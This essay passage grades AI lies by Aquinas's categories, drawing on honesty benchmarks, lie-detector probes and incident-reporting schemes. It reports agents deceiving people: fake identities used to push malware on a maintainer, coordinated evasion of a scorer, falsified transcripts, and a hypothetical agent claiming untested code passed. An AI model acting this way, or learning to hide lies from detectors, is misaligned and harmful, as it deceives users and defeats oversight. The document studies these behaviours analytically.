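In practice, the test is closer to Aquinas's definition of a lie than its written definition is. On paper, it defines a lie as a statement contrary to the speaker's belief, made with the intention that the hearer accept it. But it builds that intention into the situations and does not check for it in each reply, so it measures only whether the statement contradicts the belief. A model that wrongly believes the poverty rate was below 5 per cent, and says under pressure that it was above, has told the truth but still counts as lying, like the man at the door when the family had already left.

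Most of the 30 models that Ren and colleagues tested lied in more than a third of cases. Among the ten models whose rates they list, Grok 2 lied most often (63 per cent) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least (26.6 per cent). No model in the main comparison gave an openly honest answer in more than 46 per cent of cases, because many replies evaded the question. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The comparison by size may stay relevant for longer. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A penalty for false statements would mostly have favoured the larger models because they knew more.

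Some evidence suggests that the test detects lies and not confusion. In a follow-up, the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier reply had been true. Its answers agreed with the test's verdict in 83.6 per cent of the cases where it had been clearly honest or dishonest. When people labelled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automatic procedure 86.4 per cent of the time. That is good enough to compare models, but less reassuring for a scorer used to assign penalties, since some of its errors would penalise honest replies.

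Ren and colleagues also tried to explain why some models lie more than others. They had each model choose between many pairs of outcomes, and used its choices to estimate how much it valued honest acts, such as returning a lost wallet, above dishonest ones, such as falsifying a financial report. Models that valued honesty more lied less often in the test, with a moderate correlation of about −0.5 on the broader count. They suggest that even a finished model may lie when it values honesty too little compared with its other goals. The list of dishonest acts mixes grave ones with slight ones, such as lying to a friend about why you missed a birthday party, so the result doesn't show whether models value avoiding the grave ones more.

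For a developer who wants to grade lies, the test's main drawback is that it covers only explicit false statements, and its designers removed silly or inconsequential examples, such as a request to say that the moon is made of cheese. Nearly all of Aquinas's jocose lies and many of his officious ones would be missing. The test also counts some replies as lies that a developer might not. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of case, which include not only direct false answers but also writing disinformation on request and continuing a draft that already contains falsehoods. Anthropic would not treat text written at a user's request as Claude's own assertion, and would judge it by the harm it might do.

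Another approach is to look inside the model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can train a simple detector, or probe, to tell lies from honest replies using only these numbers. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) tested this on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that four models told without anyone writing the lies for them. One group consists of lies told to users who had said they meant to do harm. On Llama, one of the four models, 125 of the 139 lies in this group were denials of knowledge. These denials are officious lies, and they can look exactly like honest admissions of ignorance. A detector that used the model's internal signs of knowing something could separate them from identically worded honest denials on two models, and narrowly on a third.

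This is close to what a scorer would need to judge formal falsity, but a probe trained on one sort of lie still often fails on others. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) therefore trains its probes on models instructed to deceive, and tests them on three other sorts of lie, including the denials of knowledge. Role-play is another difficulty, because a scorer that cannot distinguish it from lying will penalise fiction. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters whose statements contradict the facts, and reports failures.

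Uneven detection also distorts the grading. Suppose a scorer trained on malicious lies catches nine in ten of them but only three in ten kindly ones. If the penalty for each detected lie is the same, the average penalty for a kindly lie is a third of that for a malicious one, which the designers did not intend.

### Whether models represent white and malicious lies differently

Huan and colleagues report that a model's activations reflect the purpose of a lie, which matters to a developer who wants to grade lies by purpose. They studied mainly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download, and say their findings also hold for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small model. To find how lying appears in the activations, they wrote 200 pairs of prompts, one in each pair drawing out a true statement and the other a false one, and compared the activations. The typical difference between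 the two gives a direction. Adding that direction to the activations while the model runs makes it lie more, and subtracting it makes it lie less.

Huan and colleagues report that white lies and malicious lies are linearly separable in a model's activations, meaning that a flat boundary can divide the two, and that each kind has its own direction, which they can strengthen or weaken. They report the same for lies of omission and commission. If they are right, Aquinas's division of lies by purpose corresponds to a difference in the model's activations, and a scorer might one day use those activations to identify the kind of lie.

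The result doesn't prove that the model distinguishes lies by their purpose. Prompts that elicit white lies tend to be about presents and haircuts, and those that elicit malicious lies about accusations and fraud. Activations also reflect subject and tone, so a boundary between the two groups might only separate topics. A stricter test would use the same sentence in both cases, such as "Ruth is away for the week". In one version the speaker would want to let her sleep, and in the other to make her lose a job.

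Other researchers mostly sort lies by their form. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses about 65,000 examples, divided roughly equally into fabrication, omission and exaggeration, and tests detection for each separately. It starts with fabrication, which it describes as the easiest kind to detect because it directly contradicts the truth. Exaggeration is a broader category than what Aquinas called boasting, and he thought that dividing lies in this way did not settle how bad they are. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) cites work by Natarajan and colleagues, who found that different types of deception can look different inside a model, although some overlap heavily.

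If white and malicious lies had entirely separate directions, a developer could suppress the malicious ones and leave the white ones alone, and the effects of a lenient penalty for white lies might not spread to malicious ones. If the directions overlap, rewarding white lies would probably strengthen part of what produces malicious ones.

### Whether small faults spread

That last possibility resembles Aquinas's claim that venial sins dispose people to mortal ones, either through habit or by wearing down restraint. Reinforcement can give a model something like a habit by making a kind of reply more likely. It is less obvious that reinforcing white lies would make a model more likely to tell a patient that dangerous drugs are safe.

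Experiments on other faults give some reason for concern. Training a model to write insecure code without telling the user can make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. In another experiment, researchers rewarded a model for gaming its scores in increasingly serious ways, beginning with flattery. In a small share of trials it then tampered with the scoring itself, which nobody had trained it to do. Neither result settles Aquinas's question, because insecure code can do a user real harm and so was not a small fault, and the second experiment included graver steps between the flattery and the tampering.

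For a direct test, researchers would train three copies of one model. The first would get a penalty for lying so light that white lies still score higher than honest replies, and the second a penalty large enough that honest replies score higher. The third would learn a harmless quirk, such as ending replies with a proverb, to check that training itself does not cause more lying. The researchers would then put all three in situations where a grave lie would be to their advantage. If the first copy told more white lies than the others but no more grave ones, it would have learned only a habit of telling white lies. If it also told more grave lies, it would have lost something more like a general restraint. Even a small increase in grave lies would fit Aquinas's claim, since he did not think that lesser lies inevitably lead to grave ones.

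Some of Ren and colleagues' cases test whether a model will stand by a falsehood it has already stated in the same conversation. If one lie made the next much easier, these cases should have produced far more lies than the others, but no kind of case accounted for a disproportionate share. This is only weak evidence about lasting dispositions, because a conversation does not change the model as training does.

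If small faults do spread, a developer has a reason to keep white lies from scoring highest, even if he doesn't mind the lies themselves. He also has a reason to make the penalties heavier, but heavy penalties are dangerous because they fall only on the lies that the scorer detects. Suppose a model can tell the wedding speaker either a clumsy lie, which the scorer always detects, or a subtle one, which it never does. A penalty of 3 lowers the clumsy lie's score to −2.1 and leaves the subtle lie's at 0.9, above the honest reply's 0.6. The model learns to lie subtly, and raising the penalty to 30 makes no difference.

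Cundy and Gleave studied this effect by building a lie detector into the training of a model. The model either became honest or learned to deceive without setting off the detector, depending largely on how many lies the detector caught. If penalties are graded, training favours hiding grave lies most, because they carry the largest penalties. A developer might therefore do better to work on catching grave lies than on raising the penalty for them.

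Researchers at Anthropic found that a model which learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, but much less if its instructions during training had said that the cheating was acceptable. One explanation is that the model without permission learned to do what it was not supposed to do, while the model with permission learned only to cheat when allowed. The same may be true of lying. If a developer forbids white lies but sets the penalty so low that they still earn more reward than honesty, the model learns to break a rule each time it flatters someone, which could be worse than learning to flatter people who have asked for it.

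## Grading the severity of incidents in which AI systems deceive

A trained model may still deceive people in use, however carefully developers set the penalties. The company that runs it, and sometimes a regulator, then has to grade the severity of the incident, which determines the reporting deadline and how much effort goes into the response. Official schemes base the grade mostly on the damage done, while Aquinas's account suggests also considering what the lie was about, what it was meant to achieve, and whether the speaker's office bound him to the truth.

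### What the official schemes record

The European Union's AI Act is a law of 2024 that sets stricter rules for AI systems with riskier uses. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended it. A law firm's marked-up copy, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the current text. A "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

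- a death, or serious harm to somebody's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in law enforcement, must report a serious incident as soon as they establish that the system caused it or probably did. They must do so within 15 days of learning of it, or 10 if someone has died. The limit is two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or was a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms or threatens people in several member states. Reports normally go to national authorities. Under the amended text, a provider that builds both a general-purpose model and the system based on it usually reports to the European Commission's AI Office.

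The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) says that a separate article covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most powerful ones. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, gives similar deadlines for these models, but five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission had said that the reporting rules for high-risk systems would apply from August 2026. But the July amendment postponed the main obligations for many of these systems to December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), so the reporting rules will probably have little effect before then.

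Deception is not one of the four results, so a lie counts only if it leads to one of them. The Act defines "intended purpose" as the use that the provider intends for the system, and it has no term for what the system itself was trying to bring about when it caused an incident.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a scheme that also covers harm that has not happened. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) defines an AI incident by a list of harms much like the EU's, and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such an incident. A report has 29 items, seven of them compulsory. The compulsory items include severity, which the reporter can mark as a hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident or disaster. They also include the type of harm and how the system was related to it, for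 instance as a direct cause or through human error. Optional items include the industry, the number of people affected and how widely the system was in use. No item covers what the system was aiming at, although the reporter could mention it in the written description.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, has the same gap. Its *Incident 1633* (2026), on a British test in which agents deceived software developers, has fields for who developed and deployed the systems and whom they allegedly harmed, but the deception appears only in the description.

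The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran that test. Its *Incident Report* (2026) comes closest to using all of Aquinas's grounds. AISI assessed each event by its potential to cause real-world harm, and separately discussed the deception and why the agents might have resorted to it. But the report is an account of one incident, not a scale that other organisations could apply.

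| Scheme | Subject of the lie | System's aim | Damage | Duty of office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Omitted | Omitted | Actual harm | Indirectly, since the rules depend on the system's use |
| OECD framework | Only in the description | Only in the description | Actual and plausible harm | Indirectly, through industry and business function |
| AI Incident Database entry | Only in the description | Only in the description | Alleged harm | Omitted, though it names the deployer |
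| AISI's report | Described | Discussed, but left uncertain | Potential harm | Omitted |

Concentrating on damage makes sense because an inspector can establish that a patient died more easily than what a program was trying to do, and companies would dispute findings about aims. But the European Commission also wants reporting to detect risks early. A lie that was meant to do harm and failed is one of the earliest warnings a regulator could have, and under the Act's definition nobody has to report it.

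### Four cases graded twice

A woman shows a chatbot a clumsy poem about her grandmother, and it calls the poem brilliant. Nobody is hurt, so none of the schemes would count this as an incident. By Aquinas's criteria the lie is also minor, because it concerns nothing important and is told only to please. If she has said she is about to spend her savings on printing the poem, the same praise is more serious, because the truth now affects her good. A grade based on outcome would also rise, but only after she had spent the money.

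The next case involves a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to do programming tasks on its own. A programmer asks the agent to run forty tests on some new software. The agent runs none of them and reports that all forty passed. There is no damage to grade if the software works, but someone may die if the software controls a hospital pump and the pump fails.

On Aquinas's grounds, luck makes no such difference. The agent's report was a lie if its records show that it had registered that the tests had not run, even if all forty would have passed. The programmer needs the truth to decide whether to release the software, and he has given the agent a job similar to a notary's. The lie is therefore light if the software is for a hobby website and grave if it is for the pump, and an investigator can judge this on the day of the report. The investigator first has to rule out an honest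 error, such as the agent mistaking old test results for new ones.

In the third case, a clinic uses an AI system to answer patients' messages. A man writes that he has had chest pain since the morning. The system's working notes list a heart attack as a likely cause, but it tells him not to worry, because the clinic has asked it to keep patients calm. If he dies, the clinic's supplier may have ten days to report a serious incident. If the system is itself a medical device, however, its provider has to report only breaches of fundamental rights under the Act, because medical-device law has its own reporting rules. If the pain turns out to be indigestion, the OECD would call the event a hazard at most.

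By Aquinas's criteria, this lie is grave in either event, because the man needs to know that he may be having a heart attack, and the system is standing in for a clinician and should have a clinician's duty to tell him. The lie's soothing purpose does not outweigh either reason. But if the system had misread the symptoms, it would not have lied, and a scheme that graded only lies would ignore a death. Schemes that grade by outcome are clearly better here, since a regulator needs to hear about fatal mistakes as urgently as about fatal lies.

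AISI reported the last case. In July 2026 it tested seven models on cybersecurity challenges, in which an agent has to break into a simulated network. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

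In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer, one of the volunteers who decide what goes into the project, to approve the code. After an outsider warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it, then used a second account to say that it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. According to a summary of the agent's reasoning, it planned to wait a few minutes before posting so that the comment "reads as independent feedback". The agent's first account then thanked the second for its independent verification (AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison 2026).

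The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. None of the four results listed in the AI Act occurred, so the event would not be a serious incident under EU law, even if the Act covered a British test. On the OECD's scale it was a hazard or a serious hazard. AISI nevertheless says it is treating the matter as a serious incident, and Aquinas would have reached a similar verdict for a different reason. The lies were meant to make the maintainer accept code that would damage other people's property, and for Aquinas a harmful aim counts in full even when the attempt fails. The agent's further aim of solving its challenge does not excuse the lies, just as the aim of saving her brother does not excuse a woman who falsely accuses a stranger.

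| Case | Grade by outcome | Grade on Aquinas's grounds | Deciding ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for a poor poem | No incident | Light | Nothing depends on the truth |
| Forty tests reported but never run | No incident unless the software fails | Light for a hobby site, grave for a hospital pump | What the programmer needs to know |
| False reassurance about chest pain | Hazard if he recovers, serious incident if he dies | Grave | Subject matter and office |
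| Fake identities used on a maintainer | Hazard or serious hazard | Grave, if the agent had the aim its records suggest | Intended end |

Grading by outcome misses lies that happened to do no damage, and grading on Aquinas's grounds misses damage that no lie caused. An organisation could grade each incident both ways and act on the higher grade. This would take more investigation and would sometimes mean treating a harmless event as urgent, but the AISI case is a fair example of a harmless event that deserved urgent treatment.

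### Whether an AI system can have a purpose

The grade in the last case depends on the agent's aim, and many people will doubt that a program has one. Aquinas says that things without reason can tend towards an end, but only because something else directs them to it, as an archer directs an arrow (I-II q.1 a.2). The AI Act is consistent with this view, since the only purpose it defines is the provider's.

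This picture fits the AISI case badly. AISI set the agent the goal of solving the challenge, but nobody directed it at the maintainer. AISI says it never instructed the agent to deceive and that the deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task. If a purpose must belong to a person, the fake identities had none, yet they were clearly for something.

The most detailed attempt to establish what AI agents were trying to do concerns another incident from the same month. OpenAI had given its agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Hundreds of the agents ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examines why in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning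 and collaboration* (2026). It sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on a message board they had built, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the reasoning the models wrote out before acting.

A natural guess would be that the agents wanted to steal the answers. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want to find out how the scorer worked. Its account of the preceding days makes this plausible:

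1. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake, so they could not succeed honestly.
2. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They no longer needed the answers.
3. They believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw.
4. What they lacked was a way to fool this check, and most of their joint work went into looking for one. The attack grew out of that work.

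As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check, so the agents' behaviour makes sense only if they falsely believed it existed. People often infer someone's purpose in this way. If a man digs up his garden at night, we may not understand why until we learn that he thinks there is gold under it.

A sceptic can object that much of the evidence is what the agents wrote, and that a model's written reasoning may not match whatever produces its behaviour. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. It also had so much material that it left a lot of the analysis to AI agents it calls "often-unreliable". The evidence for AISI's case is thinner still. The account is AISI's own, and Scientific American reports that the institute declined its interview requests, though AISI says it intends to work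 with METR on an independent review.

AISI also can't say how far the agent believed that it was in a fictional exercise. According to the technical report, the agent seems to have mistaken the software project for part of the challenge. If it took the maintainer for a character in a game, its false identities were closer to an actor's lines than to lies, and the incident would be much less severe on Aquinas's grounds. The agent's efforts to hide what it had done don't show that it knew the maintainer was real, since a player may deceive a character in a game too. Even so, someone should ask why the agent didn't check.

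A more radical sceptic would say that "aim" is only a figure of speech here. On this view, training made some outputs more likely than others, and describing what the agent wanted adds nothing to that explanation.

For grading, a weaker notion of aim is enough. A system aims at a result, in this sense, if it keeps changing its behaviour in whatever way would bring that result about. Unlike water behind a dam, the AISI agent changed its approach when its code met resistance, by sending emails under invented names, hiding instructions for other people's AI tools to carry out, and producing a false witness. The radical sceptic can accept this description, because it concerns only what the system does.

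An AI agent's intentions are also easier to test than a human being's. Investigators can run the same model again from the same starting point and change one thing. They might tell the agent that the people it is writing to are real, or have the maintainer approve the code at once and see whether the second account still appears. They might also provide a harmless way to finish the task. If the agent takes it every time, the deception was a last resort. AISI has some evidence on this. It had misconfigured a number of runs, so the agent believed it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the rules. But in some other runs, the agent misbehaved even though it had what it needed to succeed as intended. According to The Decoder, METR also wants investigators to find out whether an agent took active steps to deceive people and whether it would have done worse in other circumstances.

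This gives an investigator a finding about the model's aims that he can check and a developer can dispute. That is enough to grade severity, though it does not show that a model can be guilty.

### A small lie told to millions

A popular chatbot may praise a million pieces of bad work in a week. Each lie is as light as the one about the poem, and on Aquinas's view no number of light lies adds up to a grave one. The official schemes offer little help in grading such a series. The OECD's definition allows a series of events to count as one incident, and a reporter can record how many people it affected but must still name a harm. The AI Act's two-day deadline for widespread infringements applies only if the lies break the law.

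Adding up the lies fails here as it does with training penalties, because enough compliments would then count for as much as a death.

When a model tells a million lies of a light kind each week, they are not all light. Suppose that one flattered user in ten thousand is about to act on the praise in a way that will do him serious harm, such as giving up his job or borrowing money. That is 100 people a week. The model may have no way to identify them, but the company can be nearly certain that they exist. In Aquinas's terms, the company foresees the harm without intending it, like the man who tramples crops while taking a short cut. If it leaves the flattery in place because users enjoy it, that decision can be grave even though almost every lie is light.

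This suggests grading the lies separately from the company's decision to allow them, and the grade for the decision should rise once the company knows about the lies. A small sample cannot show that this second grade is low, for the same reason that testing cannot rule out grave lies. If the company reads 1,000 of the flattering replies and finds nobody who was about to act on one, there could still be 3,000 such people a week.

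The damage to trust is different, because it has no particular victims. A user who learns that the chatbot praises everything will discount even deserved praise. This harms every user a little, so it seems right to fix the fault soon but not to treat it as an emergency.

### Whether a low grade leads to tolerance

Organisations use severity grades to decide what to do first, so incidents with the lowest grade, such as flattery, tend to wait. If more serious incidents keep arriving, staff may never get to the flattery and may come to think of it as acceptable. Similarly, a man who knows a lie is venial may take that as permission to tell it.

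There is little direct evidence that this happens with deception, but AISI describes a close parallel. It had let agents use the open internet because it judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models became more capable. Its general security monitoring caught the July incident only after the agent had begun to act. A low grade for small lies could become outdated in the same way, since a more capable model's small lies may be harder to notice.

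To keep a low grade from excusing a deception, a company could use the grade only to set the deadline for correcting it. The company would make someone responsible for correcting each confirmed pattern of deception by its deadline, and would grade the pattern again whenever it released a new model. Aquinas treats lesser lies in a similar way, since a venial lie deserves less blame than a mortal one but is still not permitted. To keep the work manageable, the company would log a habit of flattery once instead of logging every instance.

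Grading deception severely can encourage misreporting. If a lie brings an investigation and an error brings only a correction, the staff who write the reports have a reason to call every lie an error. Aquinas's definition of lying makes this easy because it depends on what the speaker believed, which outsiders can seldom know. A grade based on damage is harder to manipulate, which is another reason to grade both deception and damage.

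A company can also act on a fault before it has harmed any customer. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. If the report is accurate, OpenAI considered a tendency serious enough to stop a release, which a grading scheme based only on actual damage would not have required. But an AI agent can exceed its authority openly, so the case is weaker evidence that a company would stop a release over lying alone. It doesn't show how a company would treat lies as small as praise for a bad poem.
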